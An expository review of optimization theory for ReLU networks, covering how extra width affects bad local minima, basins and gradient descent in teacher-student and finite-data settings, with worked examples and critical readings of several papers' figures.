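| Rank of the data | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 504 |
| 3 | about 20,000 |
| 5 | about 16 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁴ |

The number of neurons needed depends on the rank of the data, not on the number of input dimensions or examples. Any part of a weight vector at right angles to every input vector has no effect on the network's output, so images with a million pixels that lay in a three-dimensional subspace would need no more neurons than data with three input dimensions.

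These widths are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses only neurons that start close to the right direction, but a region can contain that direction even if the start is far from it. The stated probability is slightly too optimistic. At c = 2 and k = 2 it is 63%, but the last inequality in the proof holds only when c is at least about 3.4. With c = 4 the proof is sound and gives 86%, but it needs about 40,000 neurons for data of rank 3. Even with this correction, the theorem is useful only for small targets and data with very few dimensions.

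### Independent and clustered examples

At the opposite extreme, where no training example is a weighted sum of the others, a network needs far fewer neurons. This condition requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. With n neurons and m examples, the network then starts in a region containing a global minimum with probability at least 1 − m(3/4)ⁿ, whatever the labels. For 1,000 examples, 40 neurons make this lower bound about 99%.

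This is because, when the examples are linearly independent, we can choose a neuron's weights to give any list of totals w·x on the training set. Each example needs only one neuron that is active on it and has an output weight of the right sign, which again happens with probability 1/4 per neuron. We can assign each example to the first such neuron and choose that neuron's weights so that it gives the right output on its assigned examples and a total of zero on all the others. A total of zero lies on the boundary between positive and negative, so the new weights belong to the starting region.

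Safran and Shamir acknowledge a serious limitation of this result. A network with as many inputs as training examples is prone to overfitting, meaning it can match the training labels without learning anything useful about new data. A linear model with no hidden neurons could also fit such examples exactly.

They therefore extended the result to data sets with many more examples than inputs, provided that the examples form at most d tight clusters with independent centres and that nearby examples have similar labels. A network of n neurons then starts in a region with basin value of order δ² with probability at least 1 − d(7/8)ⁿ, where δ is the radius of the largest cluster. For d = 100, 60 neurons give a bound of 97%.

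The 7/8 replaces the 3/4 because a neuron is now also useless if its boundary, where w·x = 0, cuts through a cluster. The clusters are small enough that a random neuron's boundary misses all of them with probability at least 3/4. The neuron is inactive on a given cluster half the time, so it is active there and its boundary misses every cluster with probability at least 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Its output sign is right half the time, so it is useful with probability at least 1/8.

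To be "small enough", a cluster must have a radius at most 2 sin(√(2π)/(16d√d)) times the distance of its centre from the origin, which is about 1% of that distance for d = 10 inputs and 0.03% for d = 100. The constant hidden in "of order δ²" is also large and grows with the square of the width. For example, suppose there are 100 clusters of the maximum radius, each labelled +1 or −1, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. With 60 neurons, the basin value is guaranteed to be at most about 0.14, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. The constant grows with width only because of how the proof works, since extra neurons never raise the basin value itself.

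### Fewer assumptions about the labels

Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, criticised the clustering condition as a strong assumption, close to requiring that a linear function could separate the classes. They instead assumed Gaussian inputs and allowed any two-class labels. Their network uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a constant instead of setting them to zero. They used almost the same regions as Safran and Shamir, but defined them without the signs of the output weights. They measured the size of a region by the chance that a random start lands in it.

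They proved that, as the number of examples grows, the regions containing bad minima become exponentially small compared with those containing global minima. The network needs somewhat more hidden weights than examples, but it can have far fewer neurons than examples. In their experiments, networks with about as many hidden weights as examples got below 0.1% training error, with 16 hidden neurons on a two-class version of CIFAR, a set of small colour images, and 105 on ImageNet. The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples, so it does not directly cover these experiments, but the results suggest that the required width is realistic. Sareen and colleagues bound the chance of starting close to a global minimum and find that it also grows with width in sufficiently wide networks.

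Karhadkar and colleagues removed the Gaussian assumption for ordinary ReLU networks by counting regions of weight space, each with a fixed pattern of which hidden units are active on which examples. If the gradients of the network's predictions on the different examples are linearly independent within a region, any interior point where the loss gradient is zero must have zero error on every example, so the interior contains no bad minimum. They showed that this holds for nearly all patterns once there are at least as many hidden weights as examples and the width exceeds a multiple of a logarithm. The count includes patterns that no weights can produce on the given data, which is a real weakness when there are more examples than input dimensions. To extend the result to the probability that a random start lands in a good region, they also had to assume that the examples are not too similar.

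A region without bad minima inside it can still have a high basin value, because its lowest point may lie on its boundary. Karhadkar and colleagues showed that this is rare in a wide enough network when the data have a single input and a bias. Each neuron is then active on all the examples to one side of a threshold, so only 2m activation patterns are possible for m examples. The network needs a sufficiently varied set of these patterns, and because random draws produce many duplicates, the number of neurons has to exceed m by a logarithmic factor. If at least 2m·ln(2m/ε) neurons have positive output weights and as many have negative ones, all but a fraction ε of the possible regions contain a point of zero loss.

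For 100 examples and ε = 0.01 this means about 1,980 neurons of each sign. Safran and Shamir's bound for data of rank 2, which includes data with one input and a bias, gives 504 neurons for any number of examples. That figure holds only if a two-neuron network fits the data and the basin value is 0.01. Their network has to be large relative to the target, rather than relative to the data as Karhadkar and colleagues require.

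### A path that only goes down

Safran and Shamir also have a result for networks of any depth. Suppose a continuous path leads from the starting weights to a setting with lower loss, possibly over high ridges. Under two conditions, another path from the same start leads to a setting with equally low loss, and the loss falls all the way along it. The first condition is that the starting loss is higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. The second is that, at every point on the original path, scaling up the network's output can raise the loss slightly above its starting value. For the squared error, the second condition holds if the network gives a non-zero output on at least one example at each point.

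The construction relies on the last layer being linear, so multiplying its weights by c multiplies all the outputs by c. Consider two examples, both with label 1, and the mean squared error, so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. Suppose the starting predictions are −0.5 and 0.5, with a loss of 1.25, and the original path passes through 2.5 and −1, with a loss of 3.125, before reaching the correct predictions of 1 and 1. At this intermediate point, multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.47 lowers the loss to about 1.1. In general, as c grows from zero, the loss goes from 1 to arbitrarily high values, so at each point some c produces any chosen loss above 1.

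The new path therefore follows the old one while adjusting c so that the loss falls steadily from 1.25 to, say, 1.05. At the end of the old path, the predictions are about 2.02 on both examples instead of 1. Reducing c to 1 then lowers the loss from 1.05 to zero.

Until its last stage, this path passes through networks that do worse than one that always outputs zero. Safran and Shamir connect the theorem with an observation by Goodfellow and Vinyals, who found that the loss usually falls steadily along the straight line from the initial parameters to the trained ones. The theorem is consistent with that observation but does not explain it, because the path goes through parameter settings that any training method would be unlikely to reach.

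The condition on the starting loss is also more restrictive than the paper's introduction suggests. There, Safran and Shamir write that as width increases "we are overwhelmingly likely" to begin at a point with such a descending path. What they prove is that the starting loss is higher than that of the zero output with probability at least

½ · (1 − 2^(−q))

where q is the width of the last hidden layer. This never exceeds one half. The proof compares each start with its mirror image, in which all the last-layer weights have the opposite sign and so all the predictions do too. Both are equally likely. Because the loss is strictly convex in c, the average loss of the two is higher than the loss at zero, so at least one of them satisfies the condition. Nothing in the argument covers the other one.

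For the squared error, the true probability depends on the scale of the starting weights. With a single example whose label is 1, the condition holds if the starting prediction is below 0 or above 2. If the prediction is normally distributed around zero, the chance is almost exactly 50% for a standard deviation of 0.1, 52% for a standard deviation of 1, and 92% for a standard deviation of 10. Only large starting outputs make the condition overwhelmingly likely, and width does not produce them.

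The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. One of its reviewers described the result as holding "from any random initialization", which is more than the theorem supports. The same reviewer pointed out that a descending path to the global minimum does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope, and a steep slope into a bad minimum may start at the same point as a gentle slope towards the global one.

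### Does training stay in the region where it starts?

Safran and Shamir state that all their results are geometric. They prove nothing about whether gradient descent converges, and they note that training may move from the starting region into another one. The basin value of the starting point would then be the lowest loss in a region that training has left.

The one-neuron network shows that two starts with the same basin value can have opposite outcomes, and that training can leave a bad region. If the network starts at w = 1, v = −0.5, it is in a region with basin value 1. With learning rate 0.1, the first three steps raise v to 0.16, which takes the network into the region with basin value 0, and training then succeeds. If it starts instead at w = 0.5, v = −1, in the same region, w becomes negative on the third step. The neuron is then inactive, and the loss stays at 1.

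Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, avoid the problem by drawing random activation patterns, keeping them fixed so that the signs cannot change, and solving the resulting convex problem directly. Their training loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs and a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, the result is within a factor of order √(log m) of the best loss a network can reach. The number of random patterns has to be of order log m or as large as the number of neurons in an optimal solution, whichever is greater. But the constants are large. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the formula for the sufficient width gives about 14,700 neurons at 99% confidence. In one of their tests, with 300 examples and 10 inputs, about 30 neurons worked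 well.

Kim and Pilanci extend the guarantee to gradient descent under the assumption that fewer than half of the randomly chosen initial activation patterns change during training. They checked this assumption on random data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It is reasonable in the lazy regime, where networks are so wide that each weight hardly moves. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) contrasts that regime, in which most patterns stay the same, with training from small initial weights, in which they change many times. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), patterns also become unstable when several neurons have output weights of the same sign, as they do in any network with more than two neurons. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) describes when and how patterns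 settle as an open question.

The clearest case of a network leaving its first region comes from Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with at least two hidden neurons and very small starting weights, trained to match a linear function of Gaussian inputs. They proved that SGD, using one example at a time, turns every hidden neuron until it points almost exactly along or against the direction of that function's weight vector, and that the network learns the function to any desired accuracy.

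While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so the error on each example is almost equal to the label. For Gaussian inputs, the average pull on a neuron then has the same direction whichever way the neuron points. That direction depends only on the sign of the neuron's output weight, and this sign never changes. As the neuron turns towards that direction, the sign of w·x changes on some examples. When the input has many dimensions, most neurons start nearly at right angles to their final direction, so each of them switches between active and inactive on about half of all examples.

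Only half of Safran and Shamir's description of a region, the signs of the output weights, therefore stays fixed during this kind of training. The scale of the starting weights also plays no part in their theory, because shrinking a neuron's weights changes none of its signs and so leaves the network in the same region. But that scale affects whether the network stays in that region during training.

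## What do one or two spare neurons do to bad minima?

The basin value describes the region where training starts, not the point where gradient descent stops. To study where it stops, we need a problem whose bad minima we can locate. Safran and Shamir found such a problem, and their 2017 paper began a line of work on it that continued until 2026.

The teacher has k hidden ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The student has n hidden neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Neither network has biases, and each simply adds up the outputs of its hidden neurons, so every output weight equals 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the population loss

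L = ½ E[(Σᵢ [wᵢ·x]₊ − Σⱼ [vⱼ·x]₊)²]

where E is the average over all inputs. A student with as many neurons as its teacher reaches zero loss only by copying it, and it can assign its neurons to the teacher's in k! ways. With six neurons there are therefore 720 global minima.

### Proving that bad minima exist

The gradient of this loss has an explicit formula, but nobody knows how to solve for all the points where it is zero. Safran and Shamir therefore let gradient descent find a suspicious point and then proved that a true minimum lies right next to it. The proof needs three numbers: the length ε of the gradient at the point, the smallest curvature λ there, and a bound B on how fast the curvature changes nearby. At distance t from the point, the loss exceeds its value at the point by at least

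−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

When ε is tiny, this expression becomes positive at a very small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the loss within the ball is lowest at an interior point, which is a local minimum. In the smallest case, with six neurons in each network, λ was 0.0047 and r was about 10⁻⁷. The loss at the centre was 0.025 and cannot fall to zero within so short a distance, so the minimum is a bad one. Rounding errors could invalidate this argument, so a computer calculated the bounds with guaranteed precision.

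The theorem covers students exactly as wide as their teachers, for every width from 6 to 20. It also covers students with one spare neuron when the teacher has 8 neurons or 10 to 19 neurons. The minima still exist when the input has more dimensions than the teacher has neurons. In high dimensions, they also exist for nearly all randomly drawn teachers, because random vectors there are almost at right angles to each other.

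With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. For two neurons, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* that there are no bad minima when the two teacher vectors are at most 90 degrees apart and neither student vector is zero. Every point with zero gradient is then either a global minimum or a saddle. From small starting weights, both student neurons first move close to the direction halfway between the teacher vectors, which leads them to a saddle, and only then separate.

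### How often gradient descent fails

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths up to 20. This is the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum, for some of the teachers:

| Teacher neurons | No spare neuron | One spare | Two spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
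| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

One spare neuron helps at every size, but it helps less as the teacher grows. A fixed number of spare neurons may therefore not be enough for teachers much larger than those tested, since the experiment stopped at students with 20 neurons. Finding no failures in 1,000 runs suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%, but does not rule out bad minima.

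The loss at these bad minima is still low. With 17 neurons in each network, it averaged 0.027. A network that always predicted the average label would have a loss of about 2.9, so the trapped students' loss was about 99% lower.

At the minimum found with six neurons, five student neurons almost copy five of the teacher's. The sixth should copy the remaining teacher neuron, v₁, but points away from it.

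| Student neuron | Overlap with v₁ | Overlap with its own teacher neuron | Overlap with each other teacher neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five good ones | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| The stray one | −0.60 | (v₁ itself) | 0.22 |

An overlap here is the product wᵢ·vⱼ, which would be 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for two vectors at right angles.

### Splitting one neuron

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, examined what happens to such a minimum when the student gains a neuron. Their construction replaces one neuron w by two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, where α lies between 0 and 1. For every input,

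[αw·x]₊ + [(1 − α)w·x]₊ = [w·x]₊

so the network computes the same function as before. Its loss does not change, and its gradient is still zero. But the wider network can now move in a way that the narrow one could not. Take a direction u of length 1 at right angles to w, and shift the first copy by εu and the second by −εu.

Where w·x is large and positive, both copies are active and the two shifts cancel. Where w·x is strongly negative, both copies output zero. The change therefore affects only inputs near the boundary w·x = 0. On the boundary itself, the original neuron outputs zero, while the separated pair outputs [εu·x]₊ + [−εu·x]₊ = ε|u·x|. Separating the copies thus raises the network's output slightly along the boundary. If the network's predictions there are too low on average, this lowers the loss.

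To second order in ε, the loss changes by

ε² · uᵀHu / (2α(1 − α))

The matrix H averages the network's error (prediction minus label) over the inputs on the boundary, and uᵀHu gives more weight to inputs with a large u·x. If uᵀHu is negative for some direction u, the loss falls in that direction and the split point is a saddle.

For the stray neuron in the six-neuron minimum, we can calculate H from the published weights. Of the five independent directions at right angles to the neuron, uᵀHu is about −0.05 in four and −0.09 in the fifth. If we split the neuron in half and move the halves apart along the fifth direction, the loss falls by about 0.18ε² for small ε. The student can therefore lower its loss from this point once it has seven neurons, although it was trapped there with six.

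Safran and colleagues proved that every bad minimum of a student no wider than its teacher has at least one neuron that gives a saddle when split, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. In the six-neuron minimum the lengths add up to 5.98. The condition has not been proved in general, and the best proven bound on the sum is n times larger. To test the condition, the researchers ran gradient descent 600 times for each width from 6 to 100, starting 100 of those runs from very large weights. Every bad minimum they found satisfied it, and every neuron in those minima could be split in a direction that lowered the loss.

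The theorem applies only to points that come from splitting a neuron in a narrower network. A wider student may have other bad minima, and Safran and Shamir had already certified one for a teacher with 8 neurons and a student with 9. At that minimum, seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons, and the other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, with overlaps of −0.19 and −0.49. Those two are about 40 degrees apart, so they did not come from splitting one neuron.

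In other networks too, splitting a neuron doesn't always produce a saddle. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks with smooth activations and trainable output weights. When a neuron is split, its copies keep the incoming weights and share the output weight between them. Splitting a neuron at a local minimum gives a whole set of points with equal loss. Except in degenerate cases, either all of these points are saddles, or some are saddles and some are still minima. Which points are saddles depends on a matrix much like H and on how the copies share the output weight. Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles.

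### The landscape near the best solutions gets worse

Adding spare neurons removes bad minima but makes the landscape worse near the global minima. When student and teacher are equally wide, Safran and colleagues showed that the curvature at every global minimum is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. The loss near the minimum is therefore shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent that starts close enough and takes small steps will converge. With even one spare neuron, every global minimum without zero-length neurons has points arbitrarily close to it where the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the loss is not even locally convex.

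The splitting formula shows where the negative curvature comes from. At a global minimum, a student with a spare neuron and no zero-length neurons must have at least two that share a teacher neuron, say αv₁ and (1 − α)v₁. All errors are zero there, so H is zero, and pulling the two neurons apart doesn't change the loss to second order. Shortening the student's copy of v₂, however slightly, makes the predictions slightly too low, including on the boundary of v₁, so H becomes negative and pulling the two neurons apart lowers the loss. The paper compares this to the function x²y², which is never negative and is zero along both axes, but curves downwards in some direction at every point off the axes.

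Several standard proofs that gradient descent converges therefore fail here. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, fails too. A weaker property survives. When a student has a whole number of neurons for each teacher neuron and shares the work equally among them, the loss curves upwards along most lines leading away from the global minimum. The exceptions are lines along which the neurons that share a teacher neuron move in ways that cancel out, like the two copies above. Safran and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small random disturbances still converges from a nearby start if a slightly stronger version of this property holds. For the ReLU loss, that version is a conjecture they tested numerically. (Flat directions of this kind can also slow the last stage of training.)

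Local convexity near a solution is thus a poor guide to how easy a network is to train. When the student has 17 neurons, the same number as the teacher, the loss is convex around each global minimum, but about nine in ten training runs end outside these convex regions.

### Families of bad minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, looked for bad minima in the wider network itself, instead of carrying them over from the narrower one. Their method replaces the weights by two tables of overlaps. R records the overlap of each student vector with each teacher vector, and Q the overlap of each student vector with every student vector, including itself. (The paper divides all overlaps by the input dimension, to suit its scaling of the weights.)

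For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the student only through Q and R, because the sums wᵢ·x and vⱼ·x are then Gaussian too and the overlaps fix their covariances. The overlaps also determine how Q and R change during gradient descent. For a teacher and a student of 17 neurons each, R has 289 entries and Q has 153 different ones, so 442 numbers describe training whether the input has a hundred dimensions or a million.

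The paper groups the minima into families by k₁, the number of student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons they should copy, which it calls anti-aligned. The six-neuron minimum described above belongs to the family k₁ = 1. If all anti-aligned neurons behave alike, and all the others behave alike, the conditions for zero gradient reduce to 11 equations when student and teacher are equally wide. Solving them gives a separate loss level for each family. In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered around these levels.

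An anti-aligned neuron would turn round if the other neurons did not compensate for it. An identity used by Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, makes this compensation easy to see:

[z]₊ = ½|z| + ½z

The first half is the same for w and −w. A student neuron at −v₁ therefore matches the first half exactly but has the wrong sign on the second, which is linear in the input. If the other neurons did not compensate, the loss would be 0.5. But any neuron can help correct a linear error. In the six-neuron minimum, each of the five good neurons leans slightly towards v₁, with an overlap of 0.31. These overlaps add up to 1.54, and the stray neuron's overlap of −0.60 brings the total to 0.94, close to the teacher's value of 1. The loss falls to 0.025, and small movements of the stray neuron no longer reduce it.

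According to Huang and colleagues, each further anti-aligned neuron needs more compensation, until the arrangement becomes unstable. For a teacher of 17, they report where 10,000 random starts ended:

| Anti-aligned neurons | Student of 17 | Student of 18 | Student of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
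| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the listed shares from 100%. It is large for the 18-neuron student, and must consist of runs that ended with five or more anti-aligned neurons or never settled.

One spare neuron removes the family of minima with a single anti-aligned neuron. The solver found no stable solution of that kind, and no run ended in one. Families with two or more anti-aligned neurons survive, and the share of runs that end with four rises slightly. In these surviving minima the extra neuron has a non-negligible weight and the other neurons adjust to it, so they are not old minima with an idle neuron added, and the splitting theorem could not have revealed them.

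A separate experiment is consistent with the theorem about the old minima. The three researchers took bad minima of a student as wide as the teacher, added inactive neurons, slightly perturbed all the weights and continued gradient descent. The student returned to the same minimum when no neurons were added, but moved away with at least one extra neuron, even after very small perturbations.

### Conflicting success rates

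Huang and colleagues' paper gives three different success rates for a student with 18 neurons trained by plain gradient descent: 59.29% in the table of families, 64.18% in a comparison of training methods, and 57.50% in Appendix G. Each figure comes from 10,000 starts, so chance could explain a difference of one or two percentage points, but not seven. The text says that "nearly all" runs with one spare neuron converge to zero loss, but none of the three figures supports this.

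The gap is larger for a student with 19 neurons, with 99.63% in the table of families and 77.50% in the comparison of training methods. Appendix G doesn't help resolve the discrepancy because it stops at one spare neuron. The higher figure is more believable because the paper's plot of final losses for this size shows them concentrated near zero, and training the output weights as well gave a success rate of 99.48%. Safran and Shamir also saw no failures with two spare neurons. The lower figure may include runs that were counted as failures because they were still descending when the simulation ended.

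Appendix G describes its results as in close agreement with those of 2017, which is fair for equal widths but not for a student of 18. With 17 neurons, 86.79% of starts got stuck, compared with 89.7% in the older experiment. With 18, 36.88% got stuck, compared with 20.9%. Both experiments also left some runs unclassified, 5.62% in the newer one and 2.4% in the older one. On these figures, one spare neuron raises the success rate for a teacher of 17 from between 10% and 13% to between 57% and 77%. The spare neuron clearly helps, but the size of the effect is less certain than figures with two decimal places suggest.

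Two spare neurons do not always prevent training from getting stuck either. With a teacher of 20 neurons and a student of 22, some of the 1,000 simulated runs still ended at high loss.

### What changes outside the idealised setting

Some of the assumptions matter little. In Huang and colleagues' simulations with 196, 392 and 784 input dimensions, where random teacher vectors are only roughly at right angles, the loss levels blurred but stayed in place. SGD that uses a new example at every step follows the same path as gradient descent if the input dimension is high and the learning rate is small enough. Training the output weights as well barely changed the success rates of students with 17 and 18 neurons.

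The activation matters more. Anti-aligned neurons also appeared with a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative totals by 0.01, but not in a few runs with the error function, an S-shaped activation. This fits the identity above, because turning an error-function neuron round reverses its whole output, so no part of it stays correct.

Letting neurons change length also matters. In simulations where every student vector was fixed at length 1, a student with 19 neurons never got close to zero loss, because its two spare neurons could not shrink and kept adding unwanted output.

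For some teachers, no amount of extra width removes every bad minimum of the population loss. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with three neurons and two-dimensional inputs, so its weight vectors cannot all be at right angles. Its loss has a bad minimum for every student with three or more neurons, however wide. They also proved that, with two-dimensional inputs, a student with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as its teacher at any point with zero gradient. If such a student has 1,000 neurons and reaches a zero-gradient point on this loss, its neurons therefore share at most six directions. These theorems do not establish how often gradient descent from a random start would end at the bad minimum, so they do not contradict the high success rates for orthonormal teachers.

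A small change to the architecture can remove bad minima where extra width does not. Zimmermann and colleagues gave the student a trainable linear connection directly from input to output. This connection can supply the linear half of every neuron's output, so the neurons no longer have to compensate for each other's linear errors. With it, a student at least as wide as the teacher has no bad minima with non-negative output weights, provided the teacher's vectors lie in a plane and its output weights are positive. The proof checker Lean has verified this result. The result does not cover the orthonormal teachers with six or more neurons discussed above, because their vectors do not lie in a plane.

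The results above for orthonormal teachers concern the population loss, which assumes unlimited data. With limited data, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, found that extra width helps even before training begins. They used a teacher-student setup with neurons that square their totals instead of applying a ReLU, and averaged the neurons' outputs. They calculated the curvature of the training loss at a random start. With few examples per input dimension, the curvature contains no information about the teacher. Above a certain number, one or more directions of unusually low curvature stand out and partly line up with the teacher's weight vectors. Gradient descent may be able to follow these directions towards a good solution.

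Wider students generally need fewer examples to reach this threshold. At a random start, the curvature depends partly on the student's own random outputs, which have nothing to do with the teacher. Averaging over more neurons makes these outputs vary less from one input to the next, so the labels stand out more clearly. In the limit of a very wide student (but one with far fewer neurons than input dimensions), the threshold is

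p*(a + 1)/2 examples per input dimension

where p* is the number of teacher neurons and a is a constant in the loss that reduces the influence of examples with extreme labels. For one teacher neuron and a close to zero, this means about 500 examples for 1,000 input dimensions. No method of any kind can learn anything about the teacher from fewer.

Adding neurons does not always help, since it slightly raises the calculated threshold for some values of a, although this effect seems to disappear at realistic input sizes. Annesi and colleagues did not train the networks, so they did not measure how much the more informative curvature improves the final result.

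## What is guaranteed once a network is wider than its data set is large?

In the teacher-student problems of the previous section, the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, and for some teachers a bad minimum remains however wide the student is. A real training set is finite, and if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, the network can usually fit any labels exactly. Stronger guarantees then become possible. Some concern the shape of the loss landscape, while others ensure that gradient descent reaches zero training error, mostly at far greater widths. Below, n is the number of examples and m the number of neurons in a hidden layer.

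### Fitting any labels with the output weights

Suppose a data set has three examples, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and labels 2, −1 and 4. A ReLU network has three hidden neurons, each with incoming weight 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2.

| Input x | [x]₊ | [x − 1]₊ | [x − 2]₊ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The output weights 2, −5 and 8 reproduce the labels exactly. For any other three labels, there are also output weights that fit exactly, because the three columns of neuron outputs are linearly independent. With only the first two neurons, every possible set of predictions satisfies f(1) − 2f(2) + f(3) = 0. The same expression equals 8 for the labels, so no output weights fit them.

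With the hidden weights fixed, the predictions are linear in the output weights and the loss is convex in them. If the columns of hidden activations, one per training example, are linearly independent, moving only the output weights along some straight line lowers the loss steadily to zero. A point with independent columns and non-zero loss therefore can't be a local minimum.

The columns are not always independent. If all incoming weights are zero, every neuron gives the same output on all three examples. For many smooth activations, including the sigmoid (the S-shaped logistic function), such settings take up zero volume in weight space, and an arbitrarily small random change to the weights makes the columns independent. This does not hold for every activation. A neuron with one input and no bias that squares its total outputs w²x², so all the columns are multiples of one another at any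 width. A ReLU neuron that is well inside its inactive range on every example still outputs zero after a small change to its weights.

### From bad basins to none

Li, Ding and Sun (2020), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, turned this argument into a theorem that covers every continuous activation, including ReLU. They define a basin differently from Safran and Shamir, as a closed and bounded set of weight settings such that, for some distance ε, any setting outside the set has a higher loss than every member of the set within ε of it. A flat valley floor with higher ground all around it is therefore a basin, but a flat terrace with a way down from one edge is not. A basin is bad if it contains no global minimum.

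Li and colleagues proved that the training loss has no bad basin if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, where n is the number of training examples, at least one input has a different value in every example, and the loss is convex in the prediction. The result holds for any depth and any widths of the other layers. They first considered a class of smooth activations for which the last hidden layer's output vectors for the n examples are almost always linearly independent. With these activations, a steadily descending path to the lowest loss can be reached from any point by a tiny change of the weights. This rules out bad basins, because a path out of one would have to climb. Any continuous activation is a limit of activations in this class, and the absence of bad basins carries over to the limit.

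The wide layer can also come earlier in the network if the layer widths never increase after it and the later activation functions are monotonic. This brings the theorem close to some real networks. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training examples, and the widest layers of the image networks VGG and Inception have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons.

The loss can have bad basins when a network has fewer hidden neurons than training examples. Li and colleagues proved that for any n distinct one-number inputs, there are labels and a network with n − 1 hidden neurons for which the loss has a bad strict minimum, a point lower than everything around it but higher than the lowest loss possible. They also worked out an example with one hidden neuron and the Swish activation, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the labels are about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. When the input weight w and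 the output weight v are both 1, the sum of squared errors is about 10,022, and every small change to the weights raises it. At w = −12.8 and v = 359, the sum is only about 44. With three hidden neurons, the loss on the same data has no bad basin.

Li and colleagues chose the labels, and for the general theorem also the activation, to produce these bad minima. Their results therefore show at which widths a bad basin can exist, but do not imply that a typical network with n − 1 neurons has one.

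### Why bad minima survive

Ding, Li and Sun had already disproved an older, stronger theorem, which stated that a two-layer sigmoid network with at least n hidden neurons has no bad minima. They did so by constructing bad minima in smooth networks of any width (*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, 2019).

Three examples are enough to show how. Suppose the inputs are still 1, 2 and 3, but the labels are 2, 5 and 2, which form an arch. In a sigmoid network, let every incoming weight be zero and all the neurons have the same negative bias, where the sigmoid curves upwards. Each neuron then has the same output for every input. If positive output weights make the network predict 3, the average label, for all three examples, the prediction errors are e = (1, −2, 1).

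If the predictions change by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the sum of squared errors changes by

Σᵢ Δᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ eᵢΔᵢ

When a neuron's incoming weight w is small, its output is a constant, plus a multiple of x, plus a positive multiple of w²x², plus much smaller terms. The errors sum to zero when multiplied by a constant (1 − 2 + 1 = 0) or by x (1 − 4 + 3 = 0), but to 2 when multiplied by x² (1 − 8 + 9 = 2). The second sum is therefore never negative, and the loss cannot fall. Each neuron can only bend the predictions upwards at the ends, while fitting the labels requires them to bend downwards, so adding more neurons of the same kind doesn't help.

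Ding and colleagues proved that such labels exist for almost all smooth activations, at any depth and any width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The data set must contain at least three examples, and more than d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the number of inputs per example.

The two theorems are compatible because this minimum is not strict. We can shift output weight from one neuron to another, with the prediction still 3 and the loss unchanged, until one neuron's output weight is negative. Giving that neuron a small incoming weight then bends the predictions the right way, and the loss falls. The point is therefore a bad local minimum, but a path on which the loss never rises leads out of it. Sun and colleagues traced the error in the older theorem to this distinction. Its proof showed that a descending path starts arbitrarily close to every point, but the loss may rise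 on the small step to the start of that path.

However, gradient descent does not search along terraces. If it starts close enough to this minimum, the slope pushes the incoming weights back towards zero, and training stops at a loss of 2. The absence of bad basins therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed.

The example depends on its particular labels. If the last one were 2.1, the best straight line through the labels would no longer be flat, and the constant prediction would no longer be a minimum. Ding and colleagues partly removed this restriction. They showed that two-layer sigmoid networks with one input, at least n neurons and more than five examples have bad minima for a set of labels with positive volume. ReLU networks whose hidden layers are wider than the input have bad minima for almost any labels if there are more than d + 1 examples. With suitable biases, every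 neuron stays active on all the data, so the network is linear on the data and can get stuck at the best linear fit.

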